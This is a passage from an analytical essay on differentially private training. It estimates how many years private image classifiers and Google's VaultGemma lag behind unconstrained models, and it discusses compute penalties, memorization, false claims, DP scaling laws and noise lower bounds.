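In April 2022, De and colleagues made the largest single improvement. They adapted the 2016 Wide-ResNet to DP-SGD. The original network relies on batch normalisation, which rescales each image's signals using the other images in the batch. This is incompatible with DP-SGD, which has to limit each example's influence separately. Replacing batch normalisation with a method that normalises each image separately raised accuracy on images held back from training from 50.8 to 66.3 percent at ε = 8. Larger batches then raised it to 70.0 percent, and rescaling the network's weights raised it to 71.2 percent.

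Next, averaging the gradients of 16 altered copies of each image, such as crops and mirror images, raised accuracy to 78.4 percent. Because the averaging comes before the clipping, the copies count as one example and do not weaken the privacy guarantee. Averaging the parameters over the course of training raised accuracy to 79.7 percent. With still larger batches and 32 copies, the network reached 81.4 percent on the official test.

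This result was arguably private learning's equivalent of AlexNet, ten years later. Networks that learned from pixels beat handcrafted features at every privacy budget tested from ε = 3 upwards. At ε = 1, the ScatterNet was still ahead, with 60.3 percent accuracy to 56.8 percent.

Tang and colleagues overtook it there too in June 2023, with 72.3 percent. They trained a network on their random patterns, used a small part of the privacy budget to fit a linear classifier to its features, and used the rest to adjust the whole network. In an early test, training on the patterns first raised accuracy by 2.7 points without noise and by 12.5 points at ε = 1. At ε = 8 the full method reached 85.3 percent.

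Each of these scores can be matched to a year using the results of classifiers trained without privacy protection. Krizhevsky reached 78.9 percent in 2010, Coates and Ng reached 81.5 percent in 2011, and Dan Cireșan and colleagues reached 88.8 percent with deep networks in 2012.

| Private classifier, without public photographs | Accuracy | Ordinary classifiers got there in | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
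| Papernot's network, 2020 (ε = 7.53) | 66.2% | 2010 | about 10 years |
| De and colleagues, April 2022 (ε = 8) | 81.4% | 2011 | about 11 years |
| Tang and colleagues, June 2023 (ε = 8) | 85.3% | 2012 | about 11 years |

The lags are accurate to about a year. The gap between private classifiers and the Wide-ResNet's 95 percent accuracy fell quickly, from 29 percentage points to 10. But the lag in years did not shrink, and may have grown slightly, because ordinary classifiers had improved very quickly between 2010 and 2012 and private ones took about three years to make the same improvement. The vertical reading (accuracy) and the horizontal reading (time) therefore give opposite impressions, as they did for Slovenia's internet hosts.

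The lag of the best private classifier has grown since 2023 because the record has not improved. In January 2026, Mokhtari and colleagues still named Tang's method as the best without public data, and its matching date was by then about 14 years in the past. Newer methods do not always come close to the record. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) reports 72.8 percent at ε = 8 for a method that adds noise to only some of the parameters.

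A later paper, *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026), reports a higher result of 88.6 percent at ε = 8. Its method protects the images but treats the labels as public, which is a weaker guarantee than DP-SGD's. The proof also looks doubtful, because it assumes that each update depends on the images only through the network's noisy outputs, but computing a gradient also requires the network's internal response to the original image. Mokhtari and colleagues warn that mistakes in privacy proofs are very easy to make, and their public leaderboard marks each result as unverified until someone has checked it. Even if the guarantee holds, 88.6 percent is just below what Cireșan's networks achieved in 2012.

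Private classifiers that use public photographs are much closer to the frontier, though they too have improved slowly in recent years. De and colleagues reached 96.7 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2022 after pretraining on ImageNet. *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (2025) reports 97.0 percent at the same privacy budget.

The difference is larger on ImageNet. De and colleagues also trained a private network on it from scratch, at ε = 8, and the network's top five guesses included the right answer for 55.8 percent of the images. The first winner of the ImageNet competition, in 2010, scored about 72 percent, so the lag was more than eleven years, but ImageNet results don't go back far enough to measure it exactly. A year later, Berrada and colleagues started from a network already trained on JFT's four billion images. At the same ε, its first guess was right for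 88.5 percent of the images, which the best ordinary classifiers had achieved in about 2020, so the lag was three years.

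## VaultGemma: a private language model compared with GPT-2

Developers usually pretrain private language models on public text, just as they pretrain the best private image classifiers on public photographs. But that text contains personal details, and applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning leaves them unprotected. *VaultGemma* describes a language model that Google trained with DP-SGD from start to finish.

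VaultGemma has 1 billion parameters and largely follows the design of Gemma 2, an earlier family of open Google models. Google trained it from scratch on the same 13 trillion tokens as the largest Gemma 2 model, drawn from mostly English web pages, computer code and scientific articles. The privacy budget was ε ≤ 2, with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 770 words each. Google split long documents into several sequences and combined short ones into one. Sinha and McKenna explain informally that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, VaultGemma's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never saw that sequence. VaultGemma can still learn that Paris is the capital of France, because thousands of sequences mention it and no single one has much effect.

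Under the same rule, a phone number gets the full protection if it appears on one web page, but less if it appears on fifty. Together, m sequences can make any outcome more likely by a factor of up to e^(mε). At ε = 2, that limit is 7.4 for one sequence, 55 for two, 403 for three and about 1.2 million for seven, which is too high to be a practical limit.

VaultGemma's training data can contain up to seven copies of a document because Google sampled its better sources more often, and the privacy guarantee treats every copy as a separate sequence. For most sources the number was below three. These are worst-case limits, and the real leakage may be far smaller. Sinha and McKenna note that where developers know which data belongs to which user, a guarantee for each user would be better than one for each sequence.

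### Checking the scores

Google tested VaultGemma on seven benchmarks. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge contain school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text. In PIQA, it picks the practical way to do something, and in SocialIQA, the best reading of a social situation. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and TriviaQA has general-knowledge questions without answer options.

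Google compared the results with those of Gemma 3 1B and the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Microsoft researchers had earlier tested the same GPT-2 against a model of their own in *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023). They tested it zero-shot, meaning without any worked examples before the question. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Guessing | VaultGemma | GPT-2, from Google | GPT-2, from Li and colleagues | Gemma 3 1B |
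|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 26.5 | 39.8 | 25.0 | 38.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 51.8 | 51.1 | 58.3 | 71.3 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 39.1 | 47.9 | 40.0 | 61.0 |
| PIQA | 50 | 68.0 | 70.5 | 70.5 | 77.4 |
| SocialIQA | 33 | 46.2 | not given | 39.4 | 49.3 |
| BoolQ | 50 | 62.0 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 68.8 |
| TriviaQA | 0 | 11.2 | 6.0 | not given | 39.8 |

GPT-2's 39.8 on ARC-Challenge is almost certainly a mistake. It would put a model from 2019 ahead of Gemma 3 1B, and it is 15 points above the score Li and colleagues measured. The next-largest GPT-2, with about half as many parameters, scored 25.8 with 25 worked examples, according to leaderboard results rmdhirr posted in *Adding Evaluation Results*. Much larger models from later years score below 39.8 or only slightly above it. The biggest model in *Pythia* (2023), with 12 billion parameters, scored 31.8 with no examples. *GPT-NeoX-20B*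 (2022) reports 36.0 for a model with 6 billion parameters and 41.0 for one with 20 billion, both with five examples.

The simplest explanation is that a score was put in the wrong column. Google gives no SocialIQA score for GPT-2, and Li and colleagues measured 39.4 on that benchmark, very close to the suspicious number. If so, VaultGemma roughly ties with GPT-2 on ARC-Challenge, where both score near chance, and beats it by about six points on SocialIQA.

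Google and Li and colleagues agree to the decimal on GPT-2's scores for PIQA and BoolQ. On HellaSwag Google's figure is 8 points higher, and on ARC-Easy it is 7 points lower. Different scoring rules probably account for this. To test a language model on multiple-choice questions, researchers usually calculate how probable the model finds each option and count the most probable one as its answer. Long options are at a disadvantage, because every extra token multiplies the probability by another number below one. Some researchers correct for this by dividing by the length:

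- plain score = log P(option | question)
- length-normalised score = log P(option | question) / length of the option

In EleutherAI's *tuning on eval harness*, a model with 2.7 billion parameters scores 42.7 on HellaSwag under the plain rule and 55.8 under the length-normalised rule. On ARC-Easy, the same model scores higher under the plain rule, with 61.1 compared with 53.9. Google's GPT-2 scores are higher than those of Li and colleagues on HellaSwag and lower on ARC-Easy, so Google appears to have used the length-normalised rule and Li and colleagues the plain one.

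VaultGemma's largest deficit, on HellaSwag, is probably real. It would nearly disappear if Google had scored VaultGemma by the plain rule, because VaultGemma's 39.1 is close to GPT-2's plain score of 40.0. But Google's score for Gemma 3 1B is 61.0, higher than the 57.1 that Li and colleagues measured for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. A plain score that high is hard to believe for such a small model, and Google presumably scored its own two models in the same way.

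Google's technical report labels the HellaSwag results zero-shot, meaning without worked examples, but the VaultGemma model card lists the same 39.09 as a result with ten examples. One of the labels must be wrong. If VaultGemma had ten examples and GPT-2 had none, the comparison would favour VaultGemma, and its true deficit could be larger than nine points.

BoolQ and ARC-Challenge are of no use for dating VaultGemma. About 62 percent of BoolQ's answers are yes, so a program that always answered yes would do as well as either model. The ARC-Challenge result appears to be a mistake that makes VaultGemma look worse than it is. On the other benchmarks, VaultGemma is ahead of GPT-2 on TriviaQA and probably SocialIQA, level with it on ARC-Easy, and behind it on HellaSwag and PIQA. Over the six benchmarks for which Google gives both scores, VaultGemma averages 43.1 and GPT-2 averages 46.2. Without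 ARC-Challenge, the averages are 46.4 and 47.5, so GPT-2 is a reasonable match for VaultGemma.

VaultGemma beats GPT-2 most clearly on TriviaQA, which is also where it trails Gemma 3 1B by the most, 28.5 points. Both results are consistent with its privacy guarantee. Google's training data is about a thousand times larger than GPT-2's, so well-known facts recur in it very often. But much trivia is rare, and a private model has trouble learning facts that appear in only a few sequences.

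### Five years or six?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, but at first released only a smaller version. It published the full 1.5-billion-parameter version on November 5, 2019. Google released VaultGemma on September 12, 2025, 6 years and 7 months after the announcement and 5 years and 10 months after the full release. Both gaps are closer to six years than to Google's "roughly 5 years".

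The lag is shorter than 5 years and 10 months on TriviaQA, because VaultGemma scores above GPT-2, but longer on HellaSwag. The second-largest GPT-2, which OpenAI released earlier in 2019, already outscored VaultGemma on HellaSwag, with 45.6 on the leaderboard.

The six-year estimate also depends on comparing VaultGemma with a model of similar size. The alternative is to measure how far VaultGemma and its unconstrained counterpart, Gemma 3 1B, each lag behind the best models of any size, and subtract one lag from the other. VaultGemma's lag stays at about six years, because GPT-2 was among the best models of 2019. Gemma 3 1B, released in March 2025, lags by nearly five years, because OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 had achieved higher scores on most of these benchmarks by mid-2020. By this method, privacy accounts for only about one year of VaultGemma's lag.

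The two methods disagree because OpenAI made its largest model more than a hundred times bigger between late 2019 and mid-2020. In about seven months, frontier models improved by as much as the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 1B. Small models took years to improve by the same amount, since they could rely only on better methods, better data and longer training. Six years is the more useful figure for someone who needs a model small enough to run on a phone, but adding it to the lag of a large model would be a mistake.

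### The compute behind equal scores

VaultGemma needed far more compute than GPT-2 to reach similar scores. Google used scaling laws for private training to choose the size of the large batches that DP-SGD needs. Each of the 100,000 updates used about 518,000 sequences, or 530 million tokens. In total:

100,000 × 517,989 × 1,024 ≈ 5.3 × 10¹³ tokens

VaultGemma trained on 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes through the data. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives 6 × 10⁹ × 5.3 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations. This leaves out the extra work of clipping each example's gradient separately, so the actual compute was somewhat higher.

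GPT-2's compute is less certain because OpenAI never published how many times the model went through its training data. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, quotes the reasoning behind Epoch AI's estimate. The data was 40 gigabytes of text, about 10.7 billion tokens. Epoch AI considers 12 passes the most credible number but bases its estimate on 20, the average of the plausible values. Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, worked out about 42 passes from figures in another report and calls the numbers shaky.

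| Training run | Tokens processed | Operations | VaultGemma used |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | 53 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ | – |
| GPT-2, if 12 passes | 128 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 280 times as much |
| GPT-2, if 20 passes | 213 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 170 times as much |
| GPT-2, if 42 passes | 448 billion | 4.0 × 10²¹ | 80 times as much |
| A later copy of GPT-2 with better data | under 30 billion | under 2.7 × 10²⁰ | over 1,100 times as much |

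The last row is the most relevant to the compute penalty, k, because k compares a constrained model with an unconstrained one built with methods from the same period. Gundlach reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched GPT-2's HellaSwag accuracy with fewer than 30 billion tokens of carefully selected educational web text. VaultGemma's k at this level of capability is therefore around 1,000.

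This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Gundlach warns that the educational text may suit HellaSwag especially well, which would make the estimate of k too high. But VaultGemma didn't reach GPT-2's HellaSwag score even with all its compute, so the true k on that benchmark could be higher.

The estimate fits the lag. For a penalty k of 1,000 and a lag L of 5.8 years, the formula L = ln k / ln g gives a rate g of about 3.3, which is close to the rate of progress from better algorithms alone. At a rate of 10, which includes growing budgets, the lag would be only three years.

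Gemma 3 1B also scored much higher than VaultGemma with less compute. Tramel's *synthetic pretraining tracker* lists 14 trillion tokens for the largest Gemma 3, which has 27 billion parameters. Even if Google had used that many tokens for the 1B version, its training would have taken about 8.4 × 10²² operations, roughly a quarter of VaultGemma's. Comparing the two models' scores alone therefore understates how much private training reduced capability.

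Although VaultGemma performs about as well as GPT-2, a model from six years earlier, it took far more money to train. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. By January 2026, Karpathy could beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests for about $73, using eight graphics processors for three hours. Google trained VaultGemma on 2,048 of its own AI chips.

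### Memorization

Google accepted this loss to get a model that does not reproduce its training text. To test this, it drew about a million samples evenly from the different sources in the training data. It gave each model the first 50 tokens of a sample and compared the next 50 tokens the model produced with the original. An exact match counted as exact memorization, and text within a 10 percent edit distance of the original counted as approximate memorization. Every ordinary Gemma model showed some memorization, with lower rates in newer models. VaultGemma showed no exact or approximate memorization.

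Finding no matches in a million independent samples gives 95 percent confidence that the true rate for such samples is below about 3 in a million. But most text in a random sample is rare. Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) point out in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that models almost never memorize a sequence they have seen only once, even without privacy. Google's test therefore mostly missed the repeated text that a model is most likely to memorize and that the guarantee protects least.

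Diwan and colleagues deliberately chose such text, taking 15,000 passages from a public benchmark based on the Pile, a large open collection of training text. Each passage appears at least five times in the Pile, where its first 50 tokens are always followed by the same text. After excluding passages that did not convert properly to VaultGemma's tokens, they had 14,460 left.

| Model | Exact match | Match with up to 10% of edits |
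|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% |

VaultGemma reproduced about 1,100 passages exactly. With five attempts at each passage, the share it reproduced rose to 9.8 percent, compared with 13.6 percent for Gemma 2 2B. It still completed 4.3 percent of the passages when the hidden part was 75 tokens instead of 50.

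The guarantee covers single sequences, not text with many copies, so these results do not contradict it. They suggest that private training reduced memorization of widely copied text by only about 30 percent. Differential privacy may not account for all of that reduction. Gemma 2 2B is twice as large as VaultGemma, and larger models memorize more. Llama 3.2 1B is the same size as VaultGemma but was trained on different data. VaultGemma is also weaker than both, and any weaker model would probably complete fewer passages. Testing GPT-2 on the same passages would help separate the effect of privacy from that of lower capability, but Diwan and colleagues did not do this.

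Diwan and colleagues also looked for personal details by giving VaultGemma 200 short openings, such as the beginning of a sentence about a person's email address, filled in with common first names. In two cases the model produced information that they could match to a real person through a web search. This is weaker evidence than the passages, because nobody outside Google can check whether the details were in the training data, and a model that combines common names with likely employers will sometimes describe a real person by chance. The researchers themselves say that it is not calibrated evidence of memorization.

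### False statements

Most of Google's benchmarks give the model a few options to choose from. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, September 2026) examined what private models write when they have no options. The study gave each model the title of a Wikipedia article and had the model write the text. Another language model then split the text into single claims and checked them against the real article. The scores are the average percentage of claims that were correct.

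| Wikipedia articles | VaultGemma | GPT-2 | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 random older articles | 22.0 | 17.6 | 26.6 | 28.7 |
| 231 science articles created after 2020 | 39.5 | 39.1 | 50.4 | 50.3 |
| 124 articles on AI | 43.2 | 27.7 | 51.9 | 49.4 |

VaultGemma made more false claims than either of the newer models on every set. Gemma 3 1B is the same size as VaultGemma, and Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same data, so neither size nor data alone is likely to explain the difference.

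The science articles give the most informative comparison with GPT-2. Ramesh and colleagues expect that the Gemma models, including VaultGemma, trained on all of these articles and that GPT-2 trained on none. VaultGemma still did no better than GPT-2 on them, and when the researchers averaged the results by topic, a statistical test slightly favoured GPT-2. On this measure, VaultGemma's lag is at least as long as on the standard benchmarks. Its large lead on AI articles means little, because many of the products in them did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-2.

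To find out why private training has this effect, Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model, GPT-J, on new Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning without privacy raised the share of correct claims about AI from 32.9 to 37.7 percent. With privacy at ε = 16, the share rose only to 33.8 percent, and at ε = 8 it fell to 31.6 percent. The private models spread their predictions over more possible next tokens, which leaves more probability for wrong ones. When such a model has failed to learn a fact, it often makes one up instead of leaving it out.

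The privately fine-tuned models often predicted the test articles better than the ordinary model did, but they made more false claims when writing their own articles. A developer who measured the lag by comparing prediction error could therefore find none, even though readers would notice a clear loss of accuracy.

Ramesh and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, and varied how often each fact appeared. Over 15 passes through the data, an ordinary model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a model learned a fact only if it appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. At ε = 13 and below, the models learned none of the facts even at that frequency.

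These thresholds do not apply to VaultGemma, which answers some trivia questions correctly at ε = 2. VaultGemma's noise multiplier σ was 0.61, in the middle of the range that Ramesh and colleagues tried. But Google averaged that noise over half a million sequences per update, and each batch was such a small part of the data that the same σ gave a much smaller ε. The experiment by Ramesh and colleagues still shows why private training affects rare facts most.

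### Later private models

No later private model appears to have changed the estimate of about six years for the lag at release. *JAX-Privacy* (February 2026) describes the Google software behind VaultGemma. Google had by then used it to privately fine-tune models with several billion parameters, but the paper mentions no private pretraining other than VaultGemma's. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) still used VaultGemma as its example of a privately pretrained model. By December 2026, the GPT-2 that VaultGemma roughly matches was seven years old.

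## Scaling laws for private training

VaultGemma's lag of about six years comes from a single model, so it doesn't show how much the lag would have shrunk with more compute, more data or a larger privacy budget. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how all three affect a private model's loss.

### The noise-batch ratio

The privacy guarantee of DP-SGD depends on the noise multiplier σ, but how well the model learns depends more on the noise that remains after averaging over the batch. McKenna and colleagues call this the noise-batch ratio. With the clipping limit set to 1 and B examples in a batch, it is

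r = σ / B

At σ = 1, a batch of a thousand examples gives a ratio of 0.001, and a batch of a million gives 0.000001.

The researchers trained BERT models, which learn by filling in words hidden in a text. The models had between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters and trained for up to 128,000 steps. The researchers used 18 noise levels, from r = 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016) down to r = 2⁻²³ (about 0.0000001), and also trained without noise. They recorded the loss every 100 steps.

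They did not choose an ε for any of these runs. The ε that a given r corresponds to depends on the batch size, the number of steps and the size of the dataset, and a privacy accountant can calculate it without training anything. To predict the best result for a developer with N people's data, a privacy budget ε and a compute budget C, the researchers took four steps:

1. List the combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps that cost C.
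2. For each combination, calculate the smallest r that satisfies ε with N people in the data.
3. Look up the loss for that model size, number of steps and r, interpolating between the measured runs.
4. Pick the combination with the lowest loss.

The researchers can use one set of runs to study many privacy budgets and dataset sizes. If they had fixed ε during training, they would have needed new runs for each dataset size.

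They also tried to replace the lookup with a single equation, an ordinary scaling law with an added noise term. It fitted badly at high noise because the loss follows an S-shaped curve as r rises. A second equation fitted better, but they had no principled reason for its form and kept the lookup for their main results. For training longer than 128,000 steps, they extended each curve with E + A/T^α, the form Google later used for VaultGemma.

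### Smaller models and more text

With 10²² operations, the best model under ordinary scaling laws has about 10¹⁰ parameters. McKenna and colleagues found that the best private model has about 10⁸, a hundred times fewer. Private training uses very large batches, which leave less of a fixed compute budget for the model. Without privacy, the usual rule is 20 training tokens per parameter. For private training with ε between 1 and 10, good ratios typically run from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter.

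This affects the choice of an unconstrained counterpart. Google compared VaultGemma with an ordinary model of the same size, but the same compute could have trained a much larger one, with about 50 billion parameters under the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter.

Poor settings can also add to the lag. McKenna and colleagues compared their recommendations with three fixed designs, each using 10¹⁹ operations and data from 10 million people. The largest had 335 million parameters and batches of about 1,300, close to what ordinary scaling laws suggest. The smallest had 4.5 million parameters and batches of 283,000, which an expert in private training might choose. The recommended settings matched the best of the three designs with a fifth of the compute, and the largest with less than a hundredth.

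A 5- to 100-fold saving equals 0.7 to 2 years of lag under the formula L = ln k / ln g if the frontier grows tenfold a year, and 1.5 to 4.2 years if it grows threefold. Part of a long lag may therefore come from using settings meant for ordinary training.

Settings suited to training without noise remain unsuitable for private training even when the privacy guarantee is weak. At ε = 1,000, the guarantee provides no meaningful formal protection against an attacker trying to learn whether someone's data was in the training set, but the best ratio of tokens to parameters still behaved more like the ratio at ε = 1 than the ratio without noise.

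### The critical compute budget

Ordinary models keep improving as developers add compute, even at very large scales. McKenna and colleagues found that private models do so only up to a critical compute budget. Beyond it, more compute hardly lowers the loss unless the dataset or the privacy budget grows too.

The rough formula for private image classifiers, ε ≈ B√T / (σN), helps explain why. Solving it for the noise-batch ratio gives

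r = σ / B ≈ √T / (εN)

The formula doesn't include batch size because larger batches reduce the noise-batch ratio only up to a size of roughly N√(ε/T). For smaller batches, the formula is too optimistic. Training for more steps requires more noise, because each update reveals a little more about the data. A larger model has more parameters for the noise to disturb. With N and ε fixed, additional compute eventually stops helping.

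For a developer with one text sequence from each of 10⁸ people and a privacy budget of ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues give two figures for the compute at which gains level off. The figure in their main results is about 10²⁰ operations or somewhat more, with a model of 114 million parameters. The figure in their detailed results is 5.2 × 10²¹ operations, with 130 million parameters, 58,000 steps and batches of 220,000. They do not explain the difference, a factor of 52. The lower figure may mark where the curve starts to flatten and the higher one where it is flat. If the developer's compute grows fivefold a year, the two points are about two and a half years apart.

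The batch size in the detailed results fits the explanation above. The formula gives a useful limit of 10⁸ × √(1/58,000), or about 415,000, which is within a factor of two of the recommended batch size.

The next table, from the same detailed results, gives the compute at which gains stop for other budgets, with the lowest achievable loss in brackets.

| People in the data | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 |
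|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ (5.89) | 8.8 × 10¹⁸ (4.62) | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ (3.61) |
| 10 million | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ (3.73) | 3.8 × 10²⁰ (2.81) | 2.0 × 10²¹ (2.15) |
| 100 million | 5.2 × 10²¹ (2.26) | 4.4 × 10²² (1.66) | 1.0 × 10²³ (1.32) |
| 1 billion | 8.5 × 10²² (1.36) | 1.0 × 10²³ (1.23) | 1.0 × 10²³ (1.22) |

Training on data from ten times as many people lowers the loss nearly as much as increasing ε sixteenfold. For instance, the loss is 2.15 with 10 million people at ε = 16 and 2.26 with 100 million at ε = 1. A developer who can collect more data therefore has a strong reason to do so before weakening the privacy guarantee.

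The limits near 10²³ operations are less reliable. With data from a billion people, the best model has 330 million parameters at every ε, and the loss hardly changes. This may reflect the range of the experiments more than a real limit.

### The lag when the data is fixed

Suppose the developer with 10⁸ people's data has reached the critical compute budget, and the resulting model is three years behind the frontier. Unless private training methods improve, a new model trained two years later on the same data will be no better. Its matching model will be the same but two years older, so its lag will be five years.

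Matching the rivals' spending would not help. If the frontier's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year and the private developer's spending keeps pace without any gain, the compute penalty k also grows by a factor of g each year. After one year, the lag is ln(kg) / ln g, one year longer than before.

The table suggests how quickly the data would have to grow to avoid this. At ε = 1, going from 10 million people to 100 million raises the useful compute by a factor of about 140. If compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for training compute, that is enough for three years of growth. Going to a billion people raises it by a factor of only 16, enough for less than two years. A further tenfold increase would need more people than are alive. Google could scale VaultGemma further because its weaker guarantee covers text sequences, which are far more numerous than people.

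Progress can continue if all three budgets grow together. McKenna and colleagues used the accountant to calculate how r changes at a fixed number of steps. Each doubling of ε alone, or of the batch size alone, reduced r by less than the one before. Increasing both together kept reducing r at a steady rate, as did increasing data and batch size together.

"Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models" sketches a billion-parameter model trained with about 10²³ operations on data from a billion people, at a privacy level of ε ≈ 10. For comparison, it cites ordinary scaling laws that suggest about 20 billion parameters for 2 billion examples. The sketch was an extrapolation, since the largest model in the paper's experiments had 778 million parameters. VaultGemma later came close to it, with a billion parameters and about 13 billion training sequences in place of data from a billion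 people.

### How far to trust the predictions

Unlike GPT-2 and VaultGemma, BERT can use the text on both sides of the word it predicts. The experiments also used a single dataset and sequences of 512 tokens. McKenna and colleagues expect their general method, but not necessarily the exact numbers, to carry over to other models. The results are measured in loss, so converting them into a lag would still require a matching model.

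The predictions also assume that data stays useful when a model trains on it repeatedly. Every run in the study made less than one pass through its data, but the recommended settings for 10⁸ people at ε = 1 use each sequence about 130 times. McKenna and colleagues acknowledge this and say their results best describe a case where each person supplies an endless stream of new text and the guarantee protects the person as a whole. If each person supplies only one sequence, gains could stop earlier than predicted.

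A third difficulty is that all the main runs used batches of 1,024, while the predictions involve batches of hundreds of thousands. The researchers assumed that only r matters, so that a large batch with more total noise behaves like a small one with less. They tested this on their smallest model, holding r at 2⁻¹⁵. Its loss was 3.59 with batches of 128 and 4.06 with batches of 8,192, and they found no explanation for the difference. The differences were much smaller among batches of 512 and above, so the assumption probably makes the predictions only slightly too optimistic.

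VaultGemma provides the best check at a larger scale. Google repeated the scaling experiments with a revised method before training it. For each setting, Google tried seven learning rates, which control the size of each update, and estimated the best one from the results. It also did separate training runs of five different lengths instead of reading intermediate losses from one long run. Google reports in *VaultGemma* that the revised law predicted the model's final loss to within 1 percent. The approach therefore works for a next-token model of a billion parameters, at least near the settings Google chose. One model is not enough to confirm where the critical compute budget lies.

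### A lower limit on the noise

Better settings cannot remove the need for noise. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, proved a lower limit for training that passes through the data once in M updates. Strong privacy requires at least

σ ≥ 1 / √(2 ln M)

In the proof, an attacker sees every noisy update and knows all the training data, except whether one particular example is included. The attacker subtracts the known examples' contributions from each update and rescales the results, which leaves M numbers. These are all standard random noise, except that one of them is higher by 1/σ if the example is included.

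The largest of M such random numbers is typically at most about √(2 ln M). When σ is below the limit, 1/σ is larger than that, so the attacker can check whether any number exceeds 1/σ. If an example is present, this check detects it at least half the time. With 390 updates, it gives a false alarm in at most 11.5 percent of cases.

The noise limit falls very slowly as datasets grow. With batches of 256, it is 0.24 for ImageNet's 1.3 million images and 0.17 for a collection of 5.8 billion. Meeting the limit is also far from enough for good privacy. For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, noise at the limit gives an ε of at least 19.5 after one pass over the data and 104 after ten.

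Ertan and van Dijk conclude that more data alone cannot remove this bottleneck, which seems to contradict McKenna and colleagues. But the limit applies to σ, whereas learning depends mainly on r = σ / B. In one pass through N examples, the batch size is N / M, so the limit on the noise-batch ratio is

r ≥ M / (N √(2 ln M))

If M stays the same, ten times as much data reduces this limit to a tenth. If N stays the same, the developer can reduce the limit only by making fewer updates. This supports the finding that a fixed dataset restricts how much a private model can learn.

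The accuracy results in the same paper also show that r matters. Ertan and van Dijk trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for ten passes, with and without noise at the limit.

| Batch size | σ | r | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 0.0023 | 80.1% | 40.4% |
| 512 | 0.33 | 0.0006 | 70.5% | 59.8% |

The larger batch had a higher σ but lost only 11 points of accuracy, compared with 40 for the smaller one. Both losses are probably larger than necessary, because the researchers chose most of the training settings for runs without noise.

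VaultGemma took about 25,000 updates to pass through its data once, and the limit for that many updates is 0.22. Its σ of 0.61 was well above that, and its huge batches reduced r to about 0.000001. The proof therefore doesn't rule out models like VaultGemma, or better ones with more data. It also assumes an attacker who sees every update, while someone who downloads a finished model sees only the result. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to this worst-case definition of privacy and suggest studying weaker definitions. Those might allow less noise and a shorter lag, but they would also weaken the constraint.

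### Newer training methods

McKenna and colleagues used Adam, a standard optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into updates). Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues compared Adam with newer optimisers, including Muon, in *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026). They trained a next-token model with 30 million parameters on 600 million tokens. At ε = 8, the best batch size rose from 32–64 sequences to 1,024–4,096, which confirms that a different kind of language model also needs large batches.

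Muon was the best optimiser at every batch size without privacy, but Adam achieved the lowest loss with privacy, 6.33 compared with 6.51 for Muon. Privacy also narrowed the gap between the best and worst optimisers from 0.9 to 0.25. These were single runs of a small model, but they suggest that private training gains less from some of the improvements that speed up ordinary training. If that holds at larger scales, the frontier will advance faster than private models even when both have the same growth in data and compute.

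The result may depend on the task. *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (2026) reports that a private version of Muon reached 48.7 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 with batches of 4,096, compared with 39.3 percent for DP-SGD. At batches of 1,024 or fewer, Muon was 3 to 5 points worse.

Su, Guo and colleagues report in *Bigger Is Not Better Under Differential Privacy* that private fine-tuning failed on a much larger model, an image-and-text model with 11 billion parameters. They varied the noise but kept the batch size and all other settings fixed. McKenna and colleagues had found that the best settings change with the privacy budget, so this failure is weak evidence that private training cannot work at that size.

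Other researchers are changing the noise itself. DP-SGD adds independent noise at every update. *Learning Rate Scheduling with Matrix Factorization for Private Training* (2025) describes an alternative that correlates the noise between updates so that some of it cancels out. Google has used this method for language models that run on phones. It originally required a lot of memory, but *DP-λCGD* (2026) reports better accuracy than DP-SGD with almost the same memory use. McKenna and colleagues list better noise methods as a question for future work. Less harmful noise should raise the critical compute budget for a given dataset, but by how much is still unknown for a model of VaultGemma's size.

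## Adversarially robust image classifiers

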